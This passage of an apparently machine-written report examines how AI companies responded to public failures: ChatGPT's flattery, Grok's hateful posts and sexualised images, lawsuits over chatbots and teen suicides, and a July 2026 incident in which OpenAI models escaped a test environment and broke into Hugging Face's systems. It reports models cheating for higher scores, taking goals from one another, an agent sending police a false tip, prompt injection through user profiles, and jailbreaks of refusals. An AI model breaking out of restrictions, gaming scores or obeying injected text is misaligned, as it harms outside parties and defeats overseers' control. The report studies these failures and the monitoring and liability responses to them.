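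Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any conversation starts, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. To address the cause it had named, OpenAI then said it would change how it used feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

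OpenAI also changed its rules for releases. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its measurements of problems like deception mainly to track progress. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. These changes applied to future models, so they count as alignment work under the first section's test.

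OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of its release process. The scandal's clearest effect was therefore that OpenAI started using what it already knew. This is more modest than prompting a new field of research, but it fits Shah's description of companies as busy.

Some evidence suggests that the repair worked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results from a test it had designed and run itself, using prompts meant to draw out flattery. The share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5.

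Not all customers welcomed the improvement. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many people complained about losing the warmer model that the company restored it for subscribers within days. By the time OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, several families were suing over the chatbot's part in their relatives' deaths. Market pressure can discourage companies from making a chatbot less flattering, because the people whom flattery may harm often enjoy it.

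### Grok's antisemitic posts

Musk's xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that also has an account on his social network X, formerly Twitter. The account replies publicly when users mention it in a post, so strangers see its mistakes immediately, as they did with Tay.

In May 2025, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 8 July, a few days after Musk praised a new update, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

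Grok's account first announced that xAI was deleting posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This appears to describe a filter, which would leave the cause in place. xAI also investigated, and at the end of the week it apologised and published its findings, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length.

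By this account, an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions to Grok's system prompt. Engineers looked for the harmful lines by ablation (removing part of a system to see whether the bad behaviour stops) and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When the earlier posts in a conversation were hateful, the instruction to match their tone made a hateful reply more likely. The old instructions had been in use for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot.

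xAI removed the old code, said it had restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse, and published the new prompt. It called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

That diagnosis is probably right but incomplete, because none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprovoked by users. If a general instruction to be blunt and engaging can lead a model to praise Hitler, the model has a weakness that another careless edit could expose. xAI's process for approving changes also seems to have been flawed. In July it blamed an edited prompt for the second time in two months, and publishing the prompt in May had not prevented the new failure.

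The scandal did lead to some work on the model's behaviour. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, later sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). His complaint says that after "the Hitler fiasco" he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies, according to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are true, xAI started this work and then fired someone who was doing it.

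At one stage, Grok praised Musk extravagantly and rated him a greater genius than Isaac Newton, InternetUA (2026) recalled. In August 2026, users planted false and defamatory claims about Musk in their own X profiles, and Grok repeated them in public and posted a call to kill him. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone hides text where a model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. A year after xAI blamed hateful threads for influencing Grok, users could still control its posts through text they had written.

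In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked Grok last of six leading models at recognising and countering antisemitic content, and Anthropic's Claude first. In July 2026 it reported that all the leading chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. We would expect this if companies mostly repair failures in the language in which journalists and customers complain about them.

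### Sexualised images of real people

Around the end of 2025, X users found that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. In 53% of the images it found, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cited reports of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that at least 23,000 of them were sexual images of children.

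This may not have been a failure of alignment. Grok was doing what its users asked, and xAI had deliberately marketed a "spicy" mode for its video generator. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, the pictures of adults in bikinis resulted from a business decision about limits, which no training method can fix. Sexual images of children are different, because Grok violated X's own written rules by producing them.

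Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. He asked Grok to put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result, as Techdirt recounted. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences, and he accused critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users over such images, while several people were suing xAI for creating them. In the warning and the lawsuit, Musk and xAI blamed users rather than the model.

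By 15 January, X had told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it had measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. X blocked users from creating such images in countries where they were illegal and restricted the account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Blocking by country leaves the model itself just as likely to produce these images when asked, and limits its output where the company could face penalties, as the cost model predicts.

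The measures did not solve the problem. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when told that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, months after the company's pledge, an investigation found explicit material on the service, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of those pictures may have been old ones that nobody had deleted, so the Reuters test is better evidence that the fault persisted.

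### What regulators did about Grok

Officials reacted much faster than they had to any earlier failure in this report. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, according to a news report from late January. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

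Neither investigation had led to a penalty by early December. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in October. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography without proving their age, but this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has not yet said whether it believes X broke the law.

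British law also addresses only part of the problem. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so it could investigate X, which spread the images, but not xAI, which built the generator. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. X can satisfy duties under the Act by removing posts faster, and they do not require xAI to retrain a model.

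The Digital Services Act was supposed to make platforms look for such risks in advance. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Internal documents indicated that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. If that is right, the uproar over Grok's comments about Hitler in July did not lead xAI to hire many safety staff before the next scandal.

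The broadest official response is an EU ban, agreed by lawmakers in May 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to the outrage over Grok. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to make such images and those that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent them. It therefore applies to developers, including every company in the market. But it took effect only on 2 December 2026, so it has not yet shown any results, and lawmakers passed it in a package that postponed other rules on AI. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the one it already had.

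### Why the responses differed

Technical difficulty explains little of the difference between the companies' responses. OpenAI could return to an earlier model in a day, and Google could turn off the generation of pictures of people. xAI could have turned off Grok's image tools in January, since it had disabled the chatbot within 16 hours the previous July.

The customers' interests probably mattered more. OpenAI's model flattered its own users, and many of them complained. Google wanted to sell Gemini to businesses and had offended potential customers, including conservatives who accused it of erasing white people. Alphabet's share price also fell. Grok's users got the pictures they asked for, usually of women who had not requested them, and X went on offering the tools to paying users. Askell and colleagues had warned about products that harm people other than their buyers.

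French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. The suspicion is unproven, but if notoriety can attract users or investors, *L*, the company's loss from a visible failure, may be close to zero or even negative. A profit-seeking company would then have no reason to prevent the failure.

Leaders also differed in what they were willing to call a failure. Pichai told Google's staff that the company had got it wrong, and OpenAI said the same of itself in public. LeCun defended Galactica, but Meta withdrew it anyway, which suggests that one senior person's opinion need not decide what a company does. Musk has much more control over xAI than LeCun had over Meta, and he had promoted Grok as a chatbot that would say what others wouldn't, so tighter limits would have meant giving up part of what he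 was selling.

Politics also gave xAI some protection. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure from the US administration" to enforce their platform law less strictly. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the US Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over pollution from its data centre, arguing that the company's AI supported military operations. The case shows that xAI had a powerful defender, although it did not concern sexual images. Google had no such defender in the Gemini affair, when much of the anger came from the American right.

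Four companies that differ in so many ways are too few to separate these explanations. xAI's two scandals allow a closer comparison, because the company had the same owner and the same political allies in Washington both times. It disabled Grok within a day of the antisemitic posts and published the faulty instructions by the end of the week. It took about three weeks to restrict the sexualised images and published no comparable explanation. Regulators threatened much larger penalties over the images, so if fear of officials had driven xAI's response, it should have acted faster on them. The plainest remaining difference is that few paying customers wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, while many people wanted the pictures.

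## Failures followed by lawsuits or a security breach

Most of the failures described so far did companies little harm beyond bad press. Character.AI and OpenAI have since faced lawsuits from families and American states over suicides and delusions linked to their chatbots, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into another company's computers. If companies respond to how much a failure harms them, as the cost model assumes, we would expect them to have done more after these events than after the earlier ones.

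### The suits and the changes that followed

Character.AI lets people design chatbots with invented personalities and talk to them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. Two Texas families sued that December, and one of them said a chatbot had encouraged their teenage son to be violent towards his parents. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

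OpenAI's best-known case began in August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he died. That November, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and another legal group filed seven more suits in California, alleging that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, the model behind its flattery scandal, without proper testing. Four of the suits involve suicides and the others involve delusions, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits* (2025).

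State governments also took legal action against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that 42 state attorneys general demanded records the same month on how ChatGPT treats minors and why it flatters users. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

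| Legal action | What the company changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | Same day: links to a suicide helpline, a notice after an hour of use, stricter limits for minors |
| December 2024: Texas families sue Character.AI | Same week: a separate model for teenagers, and a promise of parental controls |
| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI | October 2025: a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, in force from late November |
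| August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | September 2025: parental controls |
| November 2025: seven more suits against OpenAI | January 2026: software that estimates a user's age |
| June 2026: Florida's suit and the 42-state inquiry | August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI's response to a test in early August 2025 suggests that the lawsuits mattered. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and got dangerous advice from ChatGPT. MarketBeat reported that they could easily get round its refusals by saying the information was "for a presentation". According to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, OpenAI replied that its "work is ongoing" and did not say how quickly it would fix the faults. When the Raines sued later that month, OpenAI promised parental controls the same day and released them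 within five weeks.

A death gives a company a stronger reason to act than a test does, whether or not anyone sues. OpenAI had begun reminding users to take breaks before the Raines filed their suit. Character.AI announced a change on the day a lawsuit was filed in October 2024, so it must have been preparing the change already.

The later changes are harder to link to particular suits. OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026, so almost any new feature was likely to come soon after one of them. Character.AI also faced pressures other than lawsuits. The day before it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, two US senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

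Most of the changes in the table do little to change how the underlying model behaves. An age limit keeps children away from a chatbot, but the chatbot may still encourage an adult's delusions. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the product of that name is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features rather than a separate model, and OpenAI switches them on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. OpenAI also added rules for how its models should treat minors, such as not claiming to have feelings. Training a model to follow those rules is alignment work, as is training it to respond well to someone in crisis.

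### How well the protections work

The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families. Its staff happened to be testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, so they could run the same prompts again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a doctor.

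| Share of answers to the 201 prompts that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in the third row is about six answers and could easily be chance. The fall in helpline referrals is about 20 answers and probably isn't chance. It was steepest for depression, where the share of answers naming a helpline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, and for drugs it rose from 4% to 58%. Clinicians who reviewed the new answers thought much of the advice was sound. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch.

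The testers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so they can't tell whether the teen settings caused the decline, but a teenager in crisis gets the worse answer in either case.

The testers also tried the alerts meant to warn parents. On more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, they wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after the two accounts have been linked for about three hours. It told ABC News that most of the testing may therefore have ended too soon, "making their findings inaccurate" (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026).

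OpenAI's objection is reasonable for some of the new accounts, although the institute found that others had been linked for more than three hours. It doesn't explain the results from an older account tested before the launch. Over several weeks, the testers sent that account 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and the parent received two alerts, one of them three days late. The objection also doesn't affect the helpline results, which don't depend on alerts. Common Sense Media has some reason to be lenient because it takes money from OpenAI, but it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

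Age estimation did no better. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent a week writing about middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but OpenAI's software never moved the accounts to the teen settings. Parental controls have limits too. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute pointed out that on social media such controls don't help most families, because parents don't understand or adopt them.

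An earlier round of tests suggests that companies had worked hardest on the failures that made news. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still failed to respond well to other mental-health conditions that affect young people. The best-known lawsuits were about suicide, but suicide is also the most urgent danger, so a company that cared only about its users might have started there too.

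### What the suits cost

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and told the court that high development costs had caused its failure. The lawsuits were probably one of several causes, and banning minors from its main product may have been another.

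*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta. In the cost model, losses of that size can make a research programme worth funding even for a company that cares only about money. But OpenAI can afford much more, because investors might value it at nearly $1 trillion, and $942 million would be about 0.1% of that.

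Courts have also made chatbot companies easier to sue. Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, long shielded social media companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that courts have refused to apply it to chatbots. That makes sense because the company's own model writes the harmful text.

The state suits may still encourage the wrong kind of caution. They rely on consumer protection laws and mainly allege deception. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite as evidence OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A company could protect itself by keeping such pledges, but it could also stop making them, which would cost less.

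Some of the states' demands would directly affect alignment research. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the demands include limits on self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. No court has ruled on this demand. OpenAI responded to the suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules that apply to every AI company.

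### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they got out of their restricted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) discloses that staff had seen some of the same misbehaviour in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance, so they repaired the damage and restarted the tests. Within days the models were misbehaving in the same way by a different route. OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating more broadly only on 19 July, after a security alert, and it connected its models to the breach the next day. Hugging Face had already told the public about an attack by then, so the publicity and OpenAI's discovery of a serious problem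 happened at almost the same time.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was tightening controls on its research computers, even though this would slow its research. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its founders, had publicly asked for more information. A group of 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation the same day.

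By then OpenAI had gone further than any company in the earlier cases. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It was holding back its largest planned training run while smaller runs provided more evidence that its models were aligned. After earlier scandals, Google had stopped Gemini from drawing people and xAI had briefly disabled Grok, but neither had announced a halt to training.

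Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed these "active, expensive steps" and thought they were more than talk if OpenAI kept its word. He still doubted that OpenAI could solve the harder problems ahead while treating them as ordinary engineering.

### How much of the response was alignment work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into security, monitoring and alignment. Security limits what a model can reach, monitoring catches bad behaviour, and alignment makes that behaviour less likely.

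Much of the response was security work. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, cut more of them off from the internet and began attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. These measures may prevent another breach, but they don't change a model's tendency to break rules to finish a task.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It already had software that read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but had not used it on the tests that led to the breach. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI says its current monitor would have issued an alert more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor knowing what the models had done.

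OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a set of tests occupies 1,000 chips, monitoring it takes the equivalent of about 200 more. This is a real commitment, but it amounts to less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, and little of it goes to research on making models behave better.

OpenAI's alignment work addresses the causes it identified. Its models had learned to cheat for higher scores, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and took on goals from one another. OpenAI found that a training run that helped produce the main model involved had reinforced one kind of cheating, which became more common during the run. The company is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within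 their original task over long periods.

If this training works, it fixes the root cause, and it passes the first section's test because later models can use it. But OpenAI describes it as speeding up existing work, and does not say how many people it reassigned or how much it spent. The breach seems to have made alignment work a higher priority at the company, but there is less evidence that it gave researchers a method they would not otherwise have tried.

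### Other reasons for the response

By 10 August, OpenAI had slowed development of an upcoming model, Astra, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*. The company gave two reasons, the breach and its conclusion on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

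OpenAI restricted its research computers immediately after the breach, before the decision about Astra, so that decision did not cause the restriction. The decision led to a rule that OpenAI must monitor Astra whenever the model uses tools. Either the breach or the decision could have caused the pause in training and the hold on the largest run.

OpenAI also had reasons to act that were unrelated to embarrassment, because the models had gained control of part of its own research computers. Most scandals hurt a company only if the public finds out, but a company would want to prevent this one even if it stayed secret. In the cost model, part of the loss did not depend on *v*, the chance of public blame. A racial slur in a photo app does a company no comparable harm if it stays secret, so the response to the Hugging Face incident is a poor guide to how companies will treat ordinary embarrassments.

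### What was still in force by December

The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, and some research resumed under the new controls. In September, two months after the breach, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

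It is unclear whether the largest training run is still on hold. In its August statements, OpenAI gave no date for restarting it and no measurable standard by which outsiders could tell when the models were ready. The company also promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, a change that could outlast the immediate repairs.

By early October OpenAI had fired members of its safety team who had helped investigate the breach. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute may make other employees more reluctant to raise concerns, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had abandoned its safety work.

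### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed the first of its own incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. By 9 September it had reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic blamed a setup error for connecting the tests to the internet, but also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

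In October Anthropic revealed that an internal AI agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026) writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that neither attempt had much effect. Anthropic seems to have found both incidents months later, while reviewing its records.

OpenAI's public failure may have led other companies to search their records and report what they found. If so, it contributed to safety well beyond OpenAI. Another possible explanation for the reports is that several companies' models became capable of such break-ins at about the same time. In response to the disclosures, the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading AI companies to report any known incidents of this kind immediately and help the organisations affected. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing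 a requirement on these companies.

### Whether strict liability would help

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove that it was careless. Kahn compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the animal hurts. The idea has gained support since the recent incidents.

Suppose a chatbot causes $60 million of harm a year, and a $20 million research programme would halve it. If the company is liable only when it has been careless, and courts accept the industry's usual precautions as careful enough, a company that takes them pays nothing and has no financial reason to buy the programme. Under strict liability, it owes $60 million without the programme and $30 million with it, so it buys the programme because spending $20 million saves it $30 million.

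Strict liability is attractive for alignment because no one yet knows what adequate care looks like for a very capable model. A judge would struggle to decide whether OpenAI should have trained its models differently. Under strict liability, the company, which knows most about the model, makes that decision and benefits from finding methods that no standard yet requires.

The rule works only on companies that can pay. This is a practical problem with Character.AI, which owed more than twice Disney's opening bid of $20 million for a licence to the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that the technology will probably remain in use under licence. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary harms, but probably not with a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

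Families would also still have to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death, which can be as hard as proving carelessness. Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, since they can't control what users do with them. Kahn adds that it could push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business, presumably because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

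Strict liability could also make companies look less hard for their own failures. Anthropic found its October incidents by searching its records, and under strict liability a company could have to pay for every harm that such a search uncovers. Reporting rules like the White House's order would counter this only if companies also had to keep good records and examine them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, prefers a legal duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to children, test their chatbots and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A duty of care suits children's chatbots fairly well, since psychiatrists can say what a good answer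 to a suicidal teenager includes. It is harder to apply to the models that entered Hugging Face, because experts don't yet agree on which precautions would be enough.

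## What thousands of recorded incidents show about company responses

Most of the failures in the last four sections are famous, and a company may respond differently to a failure that few people hear about. Studies based on databases of thousands of incidents partly avoid this problem because they also include many lesser-known failures.

### How incidents get into the databases

Researchers mostly rely on three public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm caused by AI systems, much like the registers for aviation accidents and software vulnerabilities. The AIAAIC Repository also covers controversies, with a focus on whether companies were open and accountable. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs the largest database, which groups news reports about AI incidents and hazards.

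All three depend heavily on the press. They miss failures that no journalist reported, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that they over-represent incidents at large, English-speaking companies. The collections also overlap. For example, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's collection both include the two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

### The responses that journalists reported

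In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied 9,705 entries from these databases, each represented by one news article. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list every response described in each article and then assign up to five labels to the list as a whole. For one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model listed nine responses, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and the use of machine learning to find the most harmful videos.

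GPT-5-mini found no response in 2,803 of the articles. Some of these articles didn't describe an AI incident, so the figure is not a count of incidents in which companies did nothing. The researchers lost another nine entries to a formatting error, which left 6,893.

The labels build on an MIT list of ways to reduce AI risks, which covered governance, technical safeguards, operations and transparency. A company can plan all of these in advance. Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories for what happens after a failure: restrictions on the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. They also added labels for investigating an incident and for training or supporting people, bringing the total to 32 labels.

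| Reported response | Share of records, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The top row does not mean that a third or more of AI developers ended up in court. In the New York case, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and OpenAI was not a party. Popchanovska and colleagues examined five records about invented court cases in detail, and none reported any restriction on the AI tool that invented the cases.

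Some other labels also describe the wrong thing. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, and the record of this incident is labeled as if the company had restricted the system. But the restricted system was Apple's news summary tool, which an article about the incident also mentioned. The article did report that ChatGPT had been changed to search current news when looking for information. That may make false claims about people rarer, but the model still tends to invent things when a search finds nothing.

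### Denial and apology

Popchanovska and colleagues found denial in 288 records, or about 4%. They interpret these denials using situational crisis communication theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed to explain what organisations say after something goes wrong. An organisation may deny responsibility, attack its accuser or blame someone else. It may also play down the problem with excuses and justifications, or try to rebuild its reputation with apologies and compensation. Its choice depends on how much responsibility other people assign to it.

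Companies discussed in earlier sections used several of these strategies. LeCun attacked Galactica's critics, Microsoft first blamed Tay's users, and Google apologised for the gorilla label. Air Canada blamed its chatbot, which had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812.

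None of these strategies changes how a model behaves. In the cost model, a successful apology lowers *L*, the company's loss from a visible failure, and so lowers the amount the company would pay to prevent the next failure.

The 4% figure is probably too low, because journalists rarely write about a company that says nothing. Some of the 288 cases are also doubtful, including one in which an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

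A company can also deny fault while making real changes. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, and Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, fixed several of the violations the authority had identified, and reopened it that spring. It said it still believed it had complied with EU law.

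### How often the response was alignment work

Of the 32 labels, "Model Alignment" is the most relevant to whether failures lead to alignment work. It is one of eleven labels for governance and technical safeguards, which together make up only about 15% of the labels in each database. If the eleven were equally common, alignment work would appear in about one record in 20.

Alignment work was probably rarer than that. Two people relabelled 300 of the records to check GPT-5-mini's work. Popchanovska and colleagues chose the 300 so that even rare labels would appear, aiming for 10 to 50 examples of each. In this sample, GPT-5-mini applied 50 labels of "Content Safety Controls", which would suit a filter or a list of blocked words. It applied 15 of "Model Alignment", and only four labels had fewer examples. Counts from a sample chosen this way can't show how common each response was, but they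 do suggest that journalists reported filters more often than alignment work.

Even those 15 are uncertain. GPT-5-mini and the two people were given only the names of the labels, without definitions. One person found alignment work in 12 of the 300 records and the other found it in 19. The two people chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 records. GPT-5-mini agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other, so its labels are about as good as a person's, but its labels and theirs both depend on guesses about what the names mean.

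#### What the press leaves out

Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem: lawsuits are public, while companies retrain their models in private. As a hypothetical example, suppose that companies retrain a model after 40 of 100 failures, and that 20 of the failures lead to lawsuits. If journalists report one in ten of the retrainings and nine in ten of the lawsuits, the database will contain 4 retrainings and 18 lawsuits. Retraining will then look less than a quarter as common as lawsuits, although it was twice as common.

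Companies have a reason to publicize their fixes, since they want credit for them. OpenAI, for example, described its repair of ChatGPT's flattery at length. If companies often did substantial alignment work after a failure, we would expect more of them to say so and journalists to report it. But a company may also prefer not to draw more attention to a failure. Microsoft's Bing team mentioned improving the chatbot's hostile behaviour without explaining how.

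Using a single article for each entry adds another bias. Journalists usually write about an incident while it is news, when a company has had time to apologise or switch something off but rarely to finish a research programme. The study also counts promises alongside completed work and follows neither over time. It is therefore good evidence that companies often restrict a product after a failure, but weak evidence about whether they later make deeper changes.

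### What companies told their investors

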